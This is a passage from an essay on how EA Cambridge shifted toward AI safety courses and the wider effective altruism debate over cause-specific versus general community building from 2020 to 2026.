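Jamie Bernardi, who helped to run that round, had written in 2024 that organisers would "never know the counterfactual", because people take a course when they are already interested in the topic. Thomas-Walters was more hopeful, suggesting that programmes compare applicants who just made the cut with those who just missed it. The two groups should be about equally able and interested, so any later difference in their careers would mostly be due to the programme. Small fellowships would have to pool their data, but BlueDot may well have enough applicants to make the comparison alone.

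Some commenters objected that this comparison would miss the most important effect, since a programme may get most of its impact from two or three outstanding people who were never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that such people were also the most likely to have entered the field anyway. She is probably right, but a programme could still help them enter sooner, which is what BlueDot claims to have done for the 85. Time to a first job is easy to measure, so her comparison could test that claim for people near the cut-off, but not for the outstanding people.

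## Did the change reflect a wider turn in effective altruism, and who disagreed?

EA Cambridge was part of a wider turn toward AI, but it moved early. Its organisers began planning the AI course in late 2020, before most of the funding arrived and well before anyone made the full case for putting AI safety groups ahead of general EA groups.

### Money and plans, 2020–2022

Around then, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published its plans for 2021. It would recruit students, especially at highly ranked universities, and it thought fellowships were one of the best ways to introduce them to EA. It would not work on "cause-specific community building", career advice, fundraising or research. CEA had recently run a hiring round for Cambridge, where the organisers soon began the kind of cause-specific work that CEA had decided not to do.

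This was probably a division of labour rather than a disagreement. CEA had a budget of roughly $6 million, wanted fewer goals, and admitted it was not confident it had picked the best ones. It had even noticed some demand for cause area fellowships among students at its events.

The EA Infrastructure Fund's grants were growing quickly, but donations to the fund fell from $1.7 million in the first eleven months of 2020 to $1.4 million in the same months of 2021. The fund covered part of the gap between its grants and donations with $500,000 from Open Philanthropy and $699,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who gives heavily to work on existential risk.

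Little of this growth went to AI. The 42 grants that Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) reported for May to August 2021 included money for forecasting tournaments, therapy for EA members, a book introducing EA to Christians, and research on mental health charities in Southeast Asia. The only grant plainly for AI safety was $50,000 for computing equipment and support, about 3% of the total. But the fund planned to assess applications from every kind of local group, including those devoted to animals or existential risk, so specialised groups could now apply for money meant for building up EA in general. One commenter, Ozzie Gooen, would have preferred cause-specific funds to pay for such work, because donors who cared about only one cause might otherwise be put off.

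Open Philanthropy gave more priority to the long-term future, as its large grant to CERI suggests. In June 2022 Claire Zabel, a grantmaker there, urged people recruiting for work on existential risk to talk more about the risks and less about EA and longtermism. (The philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, quotes her in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025).) Dewi Erwan made a similar argument at around the same time, but the AI course had opened to the public a year earlier.

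The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative had a more direct connection. CERI seems to have modelled its name on the initiative's, and the initiative helped improve the governance curriculum for the early 2022 round, although the course already existed.

Erwan and Jamie Bernardi gave more local reasons for starting the course, beginning with the reading group that was not working. In their account, the wider EA movement had helped to create the interest that the course met. Neither seems to have named a funder's strategy as a reason, though funding may explain how quickly the group was able to hire staff and start more courses.

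The organisers did not make the change because EA was in decline. Matt Reardon, who later started a project to revive in-person EA communities, remembers 2022 as the year when EA's rise seemed unstoppable, with favourable press and big groups at top universities. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ruining the reputation of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's best-known donors. Later arguments for AI groups rest partly on the damage to EA's reputation, but the collapse cannot explain decisions made in 2021.

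### The case for AI safety groups

One of the fullest arguments for specialised groups came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023; "CB" stands for "community building"). Its writer had helped set up the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and a student AI alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Before that, the writer had run both the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and Stanford's EA student group, and so had tried both approaches.

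At MIT, the AI safety programmes got about five times as many applications as the EA programmes, with similar amounts of outreach. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen winners of international competitions and students with serious research experience joined the AI safety programmes, and very few joined the EA ones. The writer thought the pattern was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge (presumably the English university), but gave no figures for them.

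The writer also argued that professors and graduate students would rather talk to a group that knows their subject, and that organisers who have to learn that subject can more easily move into research or policy. Asking students to accept EA's moral outlook first would turn away some of the people the field needs, the writer added, because many who work full-time on existential risk from AI are not mainly motivated by impartial altruism. A good AI group also teaches some of what an EA group teaches, because its members have to work out which research or policy would reduce the risk most.

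This argument assumes, as the writer said openly, that reducing existential risk from AI is probably the most effective way to do good. Anyone who doubts that has less reason to be impressed by the MIT figures. Even on that assumption, application numbers alone don't show which kind of group does more good. An AI group with five times as many applicants does only as well as an EA group whose applicants are each five times as likely to end up doing valuable work. Such a difference is conceivable because, as one commenter pointed out, people who join EA often give it a large part of their lives. The writer also suspected that many of the most useful people in AI safety had come to EA first and would not have joined an AI group.

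Such groups also risked training people who went on to make AI more powerful. The writer guessed that a group could produce perhaps ten ordinary researchers of that kind for every safety researcher and still do good, because there was already so much hype about AGI. One reply put the actual ratio at about one to twenty, but another commenter would have been surprised if it was as low as one to ten. Several people knew of graduates who wanted safety jobs but were also applying for other AI jobs. Nobody had data, and the guesses differ too much to be very useful.

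### Choosing a cause too soon

A student who joins a climate group in the first term makes friends there, learns the subject, and meets few people who have reason to recommend a different problem. Switching later means losing some of those friends and starting again as a beginner. If people are likely to choose badly at first, as EA has always assumed, a movement of specialised groups will leave many of them stuck with their first choice.

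Zach Robinson, CEA's chief executive, made a version of this argument in *Three journeys for effective altruism* (2024), the opening talk at a London conference. A college friend had spent many hours on the phone trying to interest him in working on AI, without success. He instead joined Open Philanthropy to work on global health and development, because the job let him ask how to do the most good. He later came to put AI safety first. Robinson worried that outreach for particular causes would never reach people who start by asking how to do the most good.

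He also cited a survey in which 73% of respondents said that EA's ideas had mattered more than any single cause in getting them involved in EA. But the respondents were already involved in EA, and someone who came to AI safety through a machine learning course and never thought about EA would be much less likely to answer the survey. Robinson's own story is better evidence because the direct approach had already failed with him, but it is only one case and involves a job instead of a student group.

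Erwan's career is a similar example from the English Cambridge. Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022), a podcast episode, introduces him as a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, a former executive director of EA Cambridge, and an adviser on biosecurity to CERI. Someone might reasonably cite him to defend general community building. A general EA group gave him a place to start an AI course, and he was interested enough in other problems to help build courses on those too, including alternative proteins, which a director who cared only about AI might never have thought of.

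Still, Erwan was running the group, so his career is weak evidence of what an ordinary member got from its introductory fellowship. Judging general groups by their successes also requires knowing how many directors and members did nothing similar afterwards. And he left general community building to teach particular subjects. His example supports a decent case for having general groups as places where new projects can start, but not for keeping most of the effort in them.

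Robinson did not want to choose one approach for everyone. He granted that work on specific causes could be very valuable and doubted any sweeping claim that one approach was much better. He expected AI safety to go on getting more attention than any other cause at CEA's events. (The committee that hired him had been open to a chief executive who focused only on AI.)

The worry about early choices applies less to the AI course than to a club for first-year students. Most people who took the course were already interested in AI safety, and people in Cambridge who had not chosen a cause could still take the introductory fellowship. The worry applies more to universities where an AI group has replaced the EA group.

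### Recruitment as the measure of success

Hawking argued in 2022 that pressure to produce "highly engaged EAs" led organisers of EA student groups to favour recruits who agreed quickly. For example, a newcomer called Alice might dispute an assumption in the first session, and the facilitators thank her but continue as if it were true. Another newcomer, Bob, arrived at university hoping that someone would tell him what to do with his life, and he is thrilled. An organiser who needs more engaged members by the summer will spend time with Bob, although Alice may be the one EA needs. After enough years of this, the movement loses many of the people who would have noticed its mistakes.

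Hawking had also heard of organisers who read introductions from a script and recorded private conversations in a database without asking. These complaints were about student groups in general, not EA Cambridge in particular.

Bernardi's comment under the essay, about hearing EA called a cult, gave an example from Cambridge. At a freshers' fair, an affiliated group devoted to a single problem had a table just past EA's, and people at that table overheard about ten groups of three saying that EA was a cult. Some 2,000 to 3,000 students had passed through, so this was between 1% and 1.5% of them. That is a small share, but presumably most of those who thought so didn't say it within earshot.

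Another commenter did not want the movement to give up useful methods because of a few sarcastic teenagers. Bernardi replied that these were students at a top university, many of whom would become influential, and that a group could change how it recruited much more easily than it could change its ideas. He is right about the second point at least, because a group loses very little by giving away fewer books or by lending them, as some other groups do.

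James, of the Global Challenges Project, which supports student groups, doubted that organisers were trying very hard to meet any target. Most were overstretched students with a few hours a week, and they talked to people who already agreed because it was easier. This explanation is more sympathetic to the organisers, but Alice would still leave. He suggested giving groups more resources so that organisers would have time for her, and creating more groups for specific causes so that joining would not feel like all or nothing.

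In the same discussion, a data scientist in her thirties who was about to take an introductory course asked whether EA still cared about anything except AI safety. She nevertheless liked Bernardi's suggestion of recruiting around particular causes. These views are compatible if several causes are on offer, as they were at EA Cambridge, but not if every specialised group is about AI.

The temptation to count recruits remains after a group specialises, and may grow, because new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought carefully about what to do. Hawking thought counting committed people made more sense in AI safety than elsewhere, because one person working on the problem was worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who only thought it sounded important.

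A former funder has since come close to Hawking's view. hbesceli (2026), in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, described managing CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021. CEA judged groups mainly by whether members had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs. hbesceli now thinks this was a mistake, because it gave organisers a reason to push people toward careers the funder would recognise, even while offering supposedly open-minded career advice. hbesceli was unsure how much effect this had and did not mention Cambridge. But the incentive existed while EA Cambridge was changing, and it came from general community building.

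### Social pressure in place of argument

In August 2023, a former president of Columbia University's EA group described experiencing this firsthand in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. Three months after getting involved, the writer flew to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat. Almost everyone there said AI safety was the most important cause. The writer did not know enough to argue, nodded along, and went home convinced. It took months, and rereading critics including Hawking, for the conviction to fade.

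By then the writer had started treating others the same way. At the end of an introductory fellowship, the writer asked five participants which problem they thought was most pressing. Two said global health, one said climate change, and two said AI safety, though neither of the last two had any background in AI. The writer encouraged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

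The fellowship itself doesn't seem to have been all that persuasive, since most of the group did not choose AI. The selection happened afterwards, when only the people with the favoured answer got further help. If this was common, a general EA group could end up full of people worried about AI without anyone winning an argument. (The writer conceded that facilitators probably have less influence than the essay implies, and that people who stay tend to have had similar views beforehand.)

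The writer feared that the most engaged students would end up with views strikingly similar to those of the people who compiled the EA handbook and the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. This concern challenges the idea that a general fellowship protects people from choosing too early, and it is also a small criticism of the Cambridge course. Bernardi had been less worried about this kind of influence.

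In the highest-placed reply to the essay, a commenter took it as a reason to separate the two movements. The commenter argued that AI safety was now large enough to have its own institutions, and that without it EA could go back to asking how to do the most good. The next commenter disagreed, arguing that some people put AI safety first because of EA's principles and that it made no sense to send them elsewhere for reaching that conclusion. Separation would at least make it clear to newcomers what they are joining, since students who sign up for an AI course know its subject, even if the course is one-sided.

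### The argument since 2025

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours, EA's best-known source of career advice, announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on AI, which it had already ranked as the most pressing problem since 2016. It would do little or no new research on careers in unrelated areas and would put less into general community building. It argued that AGI might arrive by 2030 and that laws and norms were not yet fixed. It called the change a bet and admitted that other causes would be more neglected as a result. In early 2026, it changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

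MacAskill addressed student groups that October, saying the shift from EA groups to AI safety groups on campuses was "probably an error, at least in extent". He argued that a typical member is about 20 and needs some three years to start contributing, so even the quickest would begin in 2028. If AGI comes very soon, they will be too late to help with technical safety. If it comes later, he thought other problems would matter relatively more, such as whether AI systems have interests of their own, or whether a small group could use AI to seize power. He added that university is one of the few times when people can spend months on a strange new idea.

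The argument from delay is weaker against the course that began in Cambridge. Its early participants tended to be a few years older, and many of them were working on AI safety by 2024. The later dates that 80,000 Hours now favours also give today's students a little more time. MacAskill himself thought there was a strong argument on the other side, which was that AI safety is booming and a university with only an EA group will miss the boom. He suggested having both an EA group and an AI safety group where possible, with shared events. He was pleased that BlueDot had added AI-enabled coups to one course's reading list, though he wanted it to go much further.

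Koehler (2025), who runs the 80,000 Hours website, came to a similar view in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*. She argued that nobody has a reliable plan for making AI go well, so the people working on it must keep changing their minds. They will also face moral questions that common sense doesn't answer, such as what humans might owe to AI systems, while money and prestige pull them in other directions. Koehler thought EA was better at preparing people for this than the professional AI safety community, which tends to avoid big moral questions. She considered whether a new movement might do better still, but thought building one would be slow and would probably fail.

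One commenter, Caleb Parikh, supported her by naming leading figures in AI safety with ties to EA. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for years EA and the overlapping rationalist community were almost the only places where anyone took AI risk seriously, so most early researchers were bound to have come through them. Eli Rose, who funds both kinds of community building at Open Philanthropy, made the better point that people from EA still seem to do unusually well now that the field is larger, for example in starting new research agendas. This was his impression rather than a measurement, but he was well placed to judge.

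Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought Koehler's picture of flexible, moral people was out of date. "EA AI Safety is a talent program for Anthropic," an AI company, she wrote, and she argued that teaching more students to think like today's EA would not make them independent. Ben West replied that people from EA usually seemed to make up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous AI safety projects he had worked on. Elmore still worried that training people for technical safety work would mostly lead them to the companies, even if they could do other things in theory.

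By this stage, much of the argument was about what kind of AI work to do. MacAskill wanted to keep global health and animal welfare, but most of the new causes he proposed concerned AI, and Koehler defended EA as a way to make AI go well. Neither gave much support to the view that the movement should spend less on AI altogether.

hbesceli had a broader complaint in May 2026. EA was dying, not for lack of members, but because it had stopped treating "How can I do the most good?" as an open question. Long-standing members no longer went to local groups or wanted the label, and community builders had mostly tried to move newcomers along routes that other people had already chosen. hbesceli wanted CEA to worry less about growth and more about whether EA lived up to its principles. But if the real aim of outreach was to get people into fields such as AI safety, hbesceli thought it would be more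 honest to recruit for those fields directly, which is what EA Cambridge had begun to do in 2021.
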